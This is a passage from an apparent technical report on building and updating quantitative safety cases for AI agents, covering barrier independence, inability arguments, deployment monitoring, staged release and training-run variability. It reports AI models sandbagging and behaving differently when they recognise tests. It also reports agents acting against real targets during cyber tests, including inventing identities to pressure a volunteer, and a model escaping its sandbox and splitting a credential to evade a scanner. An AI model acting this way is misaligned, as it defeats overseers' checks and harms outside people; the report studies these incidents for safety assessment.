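If the barriers are independent, the second factor is 1 in 100 and the result is 1 in 10,000. If B misses every attempt that A misses, the second factor is 1 and the result is 1 in 100. The result can't be higher, because an attempt that gets past both barriers must get past A. If B misses a tenth of the attempts that get past A, the result is 1 in 1,000, although B still misses only 1 in 100 overall. So, as with the leak in the previous section, the only safe bound without evidence of independence is the miss rate of the best single barrier, however many there are.

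Engineers call a shared reason for several failures a *common cause*. Bartel's example is a pair of pumps that both fail because both were badly maintained. Common causes undermined a contractor's 1965 estimates, which put the risk of a catastrophic reactor accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The regulator rejected the estimates and attributed much of the error to uncertainty about common causes.

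The agent's barriers could share causes too. Developers might have trained both on the same examples, a software update might break both, or one engineer might give both the same incomplete definition of customer data. Suppose both barriers run on one server. Each misses 1% of attempts, 0.2% because the server is down and 0.8% for unrelated reasons. The chance that both miss is then

0.2% + (0.8% × 0.8%) ≈ 0.206%,

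or about 1 in 485. That is 20 times the figure for independent barriers, and almost all of it comes from the server.

A fault tree helps to find such causes because the same event appears under both barriers. It also shows where probabilities are multiplied under an AND gate, a step that needs justification because it can badly understate the combined probability if the events are related. Adding probabilities under an OR gate never understates the total, even if the causes are related.

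Using two very different barriers reduces the danger, but it is hard to say by how much. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity makes systems more reliable overall, but they warn against assuming that the barriers fail independently. They conclude that diversity probably increases safety much more than it increases confidence in the safety case.

The developer could measure the dependence by testing both barriers on the same attempts and counting those that get past both. But supporting a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts with none getting past both, compared with 300 tests without a miss to support 1 in 100 for one barrier. For three barriers and a joint rate of one in a million, it takes 3 million attempts, as many as the direct failure count that this method was supposed to replace. Each attempt may take less work, since the tester can give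 the barriers recorded attempts without having the agent complete whole tasks. Still, most of the reduction in testing came from assuming independence, so the developer has to argue for that assumption as a separate claim in the safety case.

### Arguing that the system isn't capable of the harm

An *inability argument* is that the system isn't capable enough to cause harm, even if a user or the model tries to. It doesn't help with the agent's everyday failures, because deleting a file takes no skill. It is better suited to harms that require expertise, such as serious cyberattacks.

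Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for cyberattacks in three steps:

1. **Risk models.** The developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically minded non-expert uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
2. **Proxy tasks.** The developer replaces each risk model with tasks that are safe to test, such as security exercises with a hidden piece of text to find. Experiments or expert estimates show how well people at different skill levels do on them.
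3. **Evaluation.** Testers measure how well the system does alone, or how much it helps people. The argument succeeds if the system can't raise a non-expert to the level of the next group, cybersecurity apprentices.

Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the "easiest" risk models, because a system that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. This reasoning seems safer for people than for AI systems, which sometimes fail at tasks people find easy while managing ones people find hard. Goemans and colleagues also recognise that commercial pressure could lead a developer to choose proxy tasks that its system does badly on.

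A low score might also mean that the testers failed to bring out what the system can do. They may have given it poor instructions or tools, or the system may have deliberately underperformed (*sandbagging*). The template therefore recommends giving the system better tools and training it on successful examples before the test. Even then, an attacker might have better training data than the testers, so the developer needs a safety margin between the permitted score and the dangerous one.

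Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the proxy tasks, and the developer sets the limit for the system at 20%, in case better tools double its score after release. A system that scores 5% is safe unless later improvements multiply its score by eight. A system that scores 19% also passes, but it would reach the apprentices' level if improvements multiplied its score by only 2.1. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, small doubts about the tests, the threshold itself or sandbagging can change the conclusion.

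As systems improve, they eventually exceed the threshold and the argument no longer works. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on barriers, and then on evidence that the system won't cause harm even though it could. Developers may eventually have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems they have reason to trust.

OpenAI's cyber precautions have begun to follow this path. In December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk and relying on layers of safeguards, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. In August 2026 it tightened its internal controls after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer in this position can't claim that its strongest model lacks dangerous cyber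 skills, but it may still need to make the narrower inability claim that the model can't get past the barriers.

An inability argument also doesn't produce a failure rate. Goemans and colleagues state their objective in words ("no unacceptable cyber risk") because they think connecting test scores to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve.

### Doubt about the argument itself

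All of these calculations assume that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this assumption can matter when the calculated risk is tiny. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*).

A risk report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in 1,000. The second half of the formula then adds one in a million, which makes the total about 1,000 times the report's figure.

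Most arguments probably have more than a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten in 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 an American nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted four to eight, because the designers had left part of the reaction out of their model.

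Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated annual risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis relied on the Earth's survival so far. Observers would see that their own planet had survived even in a universe where planets were often destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, but the collider had been operating on a flawed argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same objection to a physicist's mention of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

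The formula applies to the agent as well. Suppose its event tree gives a failure rate of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the barriers share a cause nobody has noticed, in which case the rate is 1 in 100. The overall chance of a serious failure on the next task is then about 101 in a million, and 100 of those come from the doubt. Another barrier that lowered the calculated rate to one in 100 million would hardly change the total. (If a flawed argument meant certain failure, the formula would give the *x* + *y* − *xy* result for doubtful claims.)

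Ord and colleagues therefore argue that conservative estimates aren't enough. Pessimistic inputs protect against wrong numbers, but not against a wrong theory, an incomplete model or a mistake in the calculation. They recommend having other people repeat the work and looking for independent arguments for the same conclusion.

A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider used several arguments in this way. Physicists argued that any black holes the collider produced would quickly decay. If they didn't decay, they should keep an electric charge, in which case black holes made by natural cosmic rays would already have done the damage. If they were stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that still exist.

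For the agent, a direct count of failures could serve as the second argument. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. But arguments, like barriers, can fail together. If both use a grader that overlooks the same kind of leak, the chance that both are flawed could be as high as 1%.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything we can't prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A more practical problem, which they acknowledge, is that P(*X*|not *A*) is usually a guess. For the agent's ordinary failures, data soon replaces the guess, because a rate of 1 in 100 would produce 10,000 failures on the first day. A guess about catastrophe can't be corrected this way. In the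 first section, a company's lifetime risk budget came to about one in 16,000 per version. If the argument for a version has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below one in 160, and the safety case has to give some reason to believe that it is.

### Missing scenarios

An event tree gives an upper bound on the probability of harm only if it includes every important path to harm. Suppose the agent can also leak data in one task in 1,000 by a route that neither barrier covers. An agent that does its worst would then leak data at least once per 1,000 tasks, however low the barriers' miss rates were. Using pessimistic figures for the known paths wouldn't account for the missing route.

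Experience in aviation suggests that missing scenarios are a bigger danger than errors in carrying out the design. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from failing to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the engineers hadn't dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. They doubt that anyone could list enough worst-case events to cover the uses of a general-purpose AI model. Goemans and colleagues say this uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for AI safety cases. Their safety case template relies on monitoring after release to catch new types of cyberattack, though they warn that harm could occur before the developer can respond.

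Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't *scheme*, or secretly pursue aims of their own, met a similar criticism. It assumes that severe harm would require a model to understand its situation and act stealthily. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) looks for paths to harm that might not require both, such as staff relying too much on AI and letting safety measures weaken. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) supports the conservative assumption that a model is misaligned, but calls it surprising that a scheming inability argument doesn't first list the paths to harm, as safety engineers normally would.

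Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, and that regulators review it alongside the safety case. This gives the experts a reason to look for what the developer missed. A risk case can't show that the list is complete, so P(not *A*) must still allow for omissions.

### Too much pessimism

Stacking pessimistic assumptions causes the opposite problem. If each of four probabilities in an event tree is ten times too high, their product is 10,000 times too high. And if the developer assumes that the agent attempts harm in every task and that the barriers always fail together, the bound is the same 1 in 100 for every version of the agent. That bound can't support approval or help the developer choose between versions, though it doesn't show that any version is dangerous.

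Assuming the worst can also direct effort to the wrong place. Design-basis accidents had drawn attention to large losses of coolant, and only a more realistic analysis showed how much small losses mattered. It also helped regulators see that some of their rules were too strict and others inadequate. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI companies to study representative risks as well as the worst ones, partly because minor harms can become intolerable at a large scale.

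A developer can avoid some of this by being pessimistic only where evidence is lacking. The least realistic assumption about the agent is that it attempts harm in every task and nobody reacts. The barriers would catch almost all of these attempts, and the developer would withdraw the agent. Suppose the two barriers together miss 1 in 10,000 attempts, independently each time, and the developer withdraws the version as soon as the barriers catch one. The expected number of successful attempts over the version's life is then about 0.0001, however often it tries. This works only for deliberate sabotage, because no developer could withdraw the agent after every honest mistake, so someone has to distinguish sabotage from mistakes. It also fails if the barriers share a blind spot and the agent makes only attempts that fall within it, because the barriers then catch none of them.

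## Do test results hold in deployment, and what can monitoring add?

A developer who plans to withdraw a version after its first attempt at sabotage has to monitor the agent in real use. Monitoring also matters for ordinary failures, because three million tests without a failure bound the agent's failure rate at one in a million only if the test tasks come from the same operating profile as the real ones.

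Test results may not hold in deployment. Customers may bring tasks that differ from those in the tests, some users may search for requests that make the agent fail, and the agent may recognise tests and behave differently in them.

### Different tasks

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculated how far a bound loosens when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a type of task makes up a share *p* of real use, and the developer ran *n* tests of that type without a failure. With 95% confidence, the overall failure rate is at most about

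3 × (the largest value of *p*/*n* among all types of task).

In the worst case, every failure that the tests could have missed belongs to the type with the fewest tests relative to its share of real use. If the test mix matches real use, *p*/*n* is the same for every type, and the formula gives the usual zero-failure bound.

In one example, 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five types of demand, support a bound of about one failure in 1,000 demands. One type received only six tests because it was expected to make up 0.2% of real use. If its share is actually 10.2%, the bound becomes about 40 times looser. If the developer anticipates this and adds just 300 tests of the rare type, the same change in use only slightly more than doubles the bound.

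Of the agent's 3 million tests, 30,000 (1%) use administrator rights. If administrator tasks grow to 5% of real use, the bound rises from one to five failures per million tasks. The developer could prevent this by running another 120,000 administrator tests before release, which would add only 4% to the cost of testing. The original bound would then hold as long as administrator tasks made up no more than 5% of real use.

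Extra tests can't cover a type of task that nobody thought of. Suppose customers start using the agent to run their payrolls, which the developer never tested. The tests don't rule out that the agent could fail on every payroll task. If it did, one payroll task in every million tasks would be enough to reach the limit of one serious failure per million.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes an older method, which adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of a program's code runs under the new profile. The method suits conventional software, in which different tasks use different code. A neural network runs much the same code for every task, so how often each segment runs would hardly reflect a change in profile.

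### Users who search for failures

An attacker changes the operating profile on purpose. If a request makes the agent leak data on 20% of attempts, an attacker who sends it 1,000 times a day causes about 200 leaks a day, although these requests are only 0.1% of the agent's work. This can happen even if the earlier tests were representative of honest customers.

Searching for such requests is also becoming easier to automate. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

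The developer can't prepare for an attacker by testing one type of task more heavily, because the attacker chooses the type after the tests end. Limiting requests per account would reduce the damage, but an attacker can open more accounts. The safety case therefore has to rely on barriers or inability for failures that an attacker can trigger at will.

### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased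 this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

Suppose the agent recognises 90% of tests and never fails those, but otherwise behaves as it does in real use. Only 10% of the 3 million clean tests then count as evidence, so the agent's bound is ten failures per million tasks. If it recognises 99%, the bound is 100 per million.

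This correction assumes that the agent recognises dangerous tests no more often than harmless ones, but it probably recognises them more often. A test for data leaks, for example, has to contain realistic customer data, which is hard to fake. If the agent recognises every test in which it could cause a serious failure, passing any number of tests won't bound its failure rate in use. The developer can't reliably measure how often the agent recognises tests by reading its reasoning, because the agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

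Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, OpenClaw identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the agent's operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry during a security exercise. The package ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year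 2026.

Mistaking a real task for a test could matter even if the agent did it very rarely. If it made this mistake on one real task in 100,000, and destroyed data in a tenth of those cases, this alone would cause one serious failure per million tasks. A test that the agent correctly recognises as a test can't measure how often it makes this mistake.

### Two records of cyber testing

In 2026, two organisations published counts of how often models acted against real targets during cyber tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or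 organisations.

| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs reviewed | 141,006 | 122 |
| Event counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations |
| Runs with the event | 6 | 10 |
| Rate | 4.3 per 100,000 runs (0.0043%) | 8.2% |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| Internet access | On by mistake, although the prompt denied it | On deliberately |
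| Filters against cyber misuse | Off | Off |

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, and the intervals are far apart. But Anthropic counted successful break-ins while AISI counted attempts, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous the agents in AISI's tests were. In the most serious attempt, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and the volunteer refused. If none of AISI's 122 runs counts as a break-in in Anthropic's sense, they show only that the break-in rate is below about 2.4%, and Anthropic's rate is well below that.

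The denominators differ too. Anthropic's covers many exercises, and its post doesn't give the number of runs that had a working path to the internet. If only 1,000 of them did, the rate among those would be 0.6%. AISI's runs all used a hard challenge with open internet access. In some, a misconfigured prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope.

Neither rate describes a single version. Anthropic's incidents involved three models, and the company doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs each model accounts for. AISI's figures allow a rough breakdown by model. Nine of the ten runs were among Mythos 5's 43, a rate of 21% (with an interval of 10% to 36%). The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none in 44 runs between them.

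Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website.

Reviewers may also have missed some events. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July hadn't noticed the break-ins themselves.

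The records show that such behaviour can happen, and that a test can cause real harm when its isolation fails, but not how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

### What OpenAI found in internal use

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI tested the model before letting staff use it under monitoring, then saw it fail in ways that none of the tests had covered.

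In one case, OpenAI told the model to improve the training of a small language model, which was a public project, and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The project's own instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get around the scanner.

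Earlier models faced similar restrictions but usually gave up, so their clean records partly reflected limited persistence rather than respect for the rules. An evaluation can therefore look reassuring for years and then fail to predict what a more persistent model will do. Short tests can also miss a sequence of steps that defeats a safeguard, as the scanner case shows, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

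After pausing access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines the entire sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

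This is good evidence that real use can reveal failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repaired system is safe. OpenAI built the new evaluations from failures it already knew about, and the post doesn't give the number of tasks or failures, so nobody can calculate a bound from the clean weeks. Monitoring in one setting also doesn't protect another. Anthropic recounts that one day later, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

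### How much a clean month in use can show

Evidence from real use has a great advantage over tests because the tasks come from real customers. As calculated earlier, a month of use (30 million tasks) without a failure bounds the agent's failure rate at one in ten million. This bound assumes that the tasks are independent and that someone notices every failure.

The second assumption is hard to meet. A customer whose data has leaked may not find out for months, if ever. If people notice only 10% of the agent's serious failures, a month without a reported failure supports a bound of one in a million rather than one in ten million. If they notice only 1%, the bound is one in 100,000.

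Automated monitors help, but their alerts can't show which failures they miss. AISI's investigation began when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. That alert led AISI to one run, and it found unsanctioned actions in ten runs only after reviewing all 122. The agent's developer can't have people review 30 million tasks a month, but it can have them review a random sample of the tasks that the monitor did not flag.

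Suppose the monitor catches 20 serious failures in a month, and the developer also audits a random 1% of the unflagged tasks. If the audit finds one more failure, the best estimate is that the monitor missed about 100, but because this estimate rests on a single failure, the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to 560. Without the audit, the developer might have assumed that 20 was the total.

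To show by audit alone that missed failures are rarer than one in a million, reviewers would have to check a random sample of 3 million tasks and find no failures. If engineers can prove that only administrator tasks can cause serious failures, checking 30,000 of those tasks is enough. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, or about a month for 16 full-time reviewers.

The developer also has to keep sufficiently detailed logs. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can stop a self-driving car from carrying out a planned manoeuvre. In their illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four mistakes" doesn't distinguish between them. Salako and Muhammad find that such coarse logs can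 lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

They also point out that when a monitor intervenes, it becomes harder to tell whether the intervention was needed. If a car brakes and there is no crash, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to work out what would have happened without braking, which depends on a model of how other drivers would have reacted. The same applies when a monitor stops an agent from deleting a folder. The log should record the attempt, the agent's version and enough context for a reviewer to judge whether the deletion would have been a serious failure.

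### Starting small and expanding

In a *staged release*, the developer gives a new version a small share of the work and increases it as evidence accumulates. Suppose version 2 of the agent fails once per 10,000 tasks, 100 times the claimed limit, and the tests missed this. It would cause about 100 serious failures on the first day if it did all the work, but only about one if it did 1% of the work. How much a staged release helps depends on how quickly someone notices the failures and whether the developer can switch back to version 1.

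The developer still has to decide how fast to expand. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, derive a rule for this. They ask how much longer a system can operate before the chance of any accident exceeds an accepted level, and call that amount of operation the *confidence horizon*. Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference:

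1. Before release, the assessor states a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous faults and will therefore never fail.
2. The system then operates for a while without an accident. If it does have a fault, let *x* be the chance that it would have got through this period anyway.
3. The assessor wants to know about a future period *k* times as long. A faulty system would get through both periods with probability *x*^(1+*k*).

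The probability of no accident in the future period is then

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1+*k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*].

Since *x* is unknown, the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. If *P* is 92%, the result is about 95% for a future period five times as long as the past one. If the future period is only as long as the past one, a *P* of 82% is enough for the same confidence.

The method is called "bootstrapping" because each stage of accident-free operation supports the next. With *P* at 92%, a developer could allow 1,000 tasks on the first day, 5,000 on the second, 30,000 on the third, 180,000 on the fourth and 1.08 million on the fifth. The first day has no past operation behind it, so its chance of an accident could be as high as 8%. Each later stage has at most about a 5% chance if the earlier stages were free of accidents. The chance of an accident across all the stages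 can't exceed 8% either, because the assessor is 92% confident that the system will never fail.

Bishop and colleagues were writing about vehicles, and a growing fleet reaches its confidence horizon sooner. In one example, five vehicles operate safely for 24 months, which would justify another 120 months with the same five. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles every month, the horizon drops to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. Factory capacity limits how fast a car maker's fleet can grow, but an AI developer can run a thousand more copies of a model within hours, so it has to set its own limit.

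The method suits simple systems best. Bishop and colleagues think a high *P* might be plausible for a vehicle in a mine or a factory whose safety monitor has one simple job. They don't expect it for a car on public roads, and it would be even harder to defend for the agent. As a substitute, they suggest using the probability that the failure rate is below some very low figure. This works for periods short enough that a failure at that rate would be unlikely.

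Suppose the developer is 92% confident that the agent's failure rate is at most one in ten million. Over the first four days of the schedule above, the agent completes 216,000 tasks, and even a version that meets this bound has up to a 2% chance of failing at least once. On the fifth day alone, that chance rises to about 10%. The bootstrapping argument therefore stops working just as the agent reaches its full workload. From then on, the developer has to ask how many failures occur, because even a version that meets the bound will have some.

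A single accident destroys all confidence under this method. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong sign that something is wrong. They also warn that the calculation assumes the system and the kind of use stay the same. Every retrained version of the agent would have to repeat the stages, unless the developer can show that it is no worse than the last.

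### Harm that cannot be undone

Evidence from use comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. A month without failures bounds the agent's failure rate at one in ten million tasks, which still allows a failure every ten days. That may be acceptable for lost files. For catastrophes, the bound is about 140,000 times higher than the lifetime budget in the first section, which allowed at most about seven in ten trillion tasks to end in one.

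A longer record without failures wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer takes the risk while collecting the evidence. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) shows that most of the risk in early operation comes from doubt about the safety claim. In its example, an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once per billion demands, but accepts that the rate could otherwise be as high as one in 1,000. The chance of a failure on the next demand could then be about one in 100,000.

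Operating without failures gradually reduces the doubt, but it can't reduce the risk already taken. If the figures in that example applied to catastrophes caused by a new AI version, its first 1,000 tasks would carry up to a 0.6% chance of catastrophe. That is about 100 times the budget of one in 16,000 per version, and the developer would have taken that risk in the smallest stage of the release.

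Staging also assumes that harm grows with the number of tasks. This is true of lost files, but a model that secretly copied itself to an outside computer would need to succeed only once. A model with harmful aims might also behave well while its access was limited, because it had no opportunity to cause harm or was waiting for a better one. Weeks of harmless work would then be weak evidence about what it would do with wider access. For harms of this kind, the main argument has to be complete before release, and monitoring can only be an additional barrier.

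### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case written before release can become outdated without anyone noticing. The American standard UL 4600 for self-driving vehicles therefore calls for manufacturers to update the safety case with evidence from operation. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing the same for AI systems and partly automating the updates. The developer links claims in the safety case to measurements, called *safety performance indicators*, and sets a limit for each. When a measurement crosses its limit, software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide what to do.

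For the agent, the claim tree in the first section could have these indicators:

| Claim | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below one in a million | Serious failures found by the monitor and the random audit | An average of one per day |
| Customers use the agent as the tests assumed | Share of tasks with administrator rights | 5%, if the developer ran the 120,000 extra tests |
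| Customers use the version that the developer tested | Fingerprint of the model file | Any difference |

Retraining invalidates the test results under the first claim, and the last indicator would respond to it immediately. The others react more slowly. If the agent's rate of serious failures doubled from one to two a day, the developer would need about two and a half weeks of counting to detect the change with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it. By then the agent would have caused about 17 serious failures beyond the number expected.

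Near misses are more common than failures, so developers may want to use them as an earlier warning. For self-driving cars, the usual measure of near misses is how often a human driver has to take over. Zhao and colleagues show why extrapolating a downward trend in take-overs isn't a suitable basis for safety claims. A rise in near misses is a good reason to investigate, but a fall doesn't prove that serious failures have become proportionally rarer.

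Other research addresses how confidence in each claim should change. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each driving situation and updates it as evidence arrives, so the developer can more easily account for a change in the mix of situations by recombining the estimates. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) also revises confidence while the system is running. Subjective logic distinguishes disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence. This is useful for a newly retrained version, which may have no recorded failures only because it has little operating history.

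Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument still has to be correct, particularly for severe risks. Automatic updates can alert the developer when a measured assumption no longer holds, but they can't detect a danger that nobody defined an indicator for. OpenAI's internal monitoring was useful partly because people looked at what the model was doing and recognised failures that weren't on any list.

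## How much does behaviour change from one training run to the next?

A newly retrained agent has no operating history, so its developer would like to rely on the old version's record. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the two versions differ. Five things can change between them:

- the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples
- the training data
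- the rewards the model receives during training, and the graders that assign them
- further fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller dataset
- the base model, which comes from *pretraining* on a huge amount of text, before the developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests

A new release usually changes several of these at once. To separate their effects, researchers have to repeat the training and change one thing at a time, which is affordable mainly for small models.

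### Equal scores, different failures

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test cases from the same source as the training data. Training rewards good performance on such cases, so it doesn't favour any of these models over the others. Which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

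In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies were 75.9% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary photographs, two copies typically gave different answers for 16% of the images.

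Behaviour still varied between models that started from the same pretrained weights. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier from one set of weights. The copies' accuracy again varied by about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, but by 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

The same thing could happen to the agent. Suppose the backup folders from the red-teaming example appear in one task in 100,000, and that version 1 handles them correctly but version 2 always deletes the wrong files in them. Version 2 would fail at ten times the claimed limit, but its success rate over all tasks would be only 0.001 percentage points lower. A test of 10,000 ordinary tasks would have a 90% chance of including no such folder.

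Some defects recur in every training run. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any version with the best possible score would have used them. A developer can learn about this kind of defect by studying an old version. But a defect that arose by chance may be absent from the next version, and a different one may appear.

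### Repeating the same training

The most detailed evidence on safety training comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used three base models from each of 25 "data recipes", which are different collections of pretraining text. The three models from each recipe differed only in their pretraining seed. Every base model then received the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models with about a billion parameters each.

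Every model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests written to get around safety training. Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed to refuse each request, then correlated these rates for every pair of models. They corrected the correlations for the noise from having only 20 responses per request.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates across requests | Chance that a request that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
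|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating only the safety training left the models' weak points almost unchanged. Repeating the pretraining changed those weak points noticeably, and also changing the pretraining data made little further difference. The same type of attack was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just a data recipe.

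Reusing the random seed makes training runs only slightly more consistent. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed. Models built on different runs from this seed had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds and the same data. Graphics processors don't always perform calculations in the same order, which can cause tiny rounding differences that grow over a long training run. A developer therefore can't assume that recording the seed is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour.

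The data mattered more for how *often* a model failed. Differences between data recipes accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average failure rates, pretraining runs for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain (the 95% interval for data recipes is 12% to 70%), but chance in training seems to have mattered about as much as the choice of data. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, the result contradicted the averages over all six models per recipe 23.4% of the time.

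The study also found that much of the models' behaviour was stable across training runs. A single model's average failure rate typically differed from the average for its data recipe by only 3.4 percentage points. The average over all models was 53%, though an audit of the automated grader put the true figure nearer 28%. On the 10% of requests that one model failed most often, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed only 7% less often. The requests that one version fails most often are therefore a good place to start testing the next.

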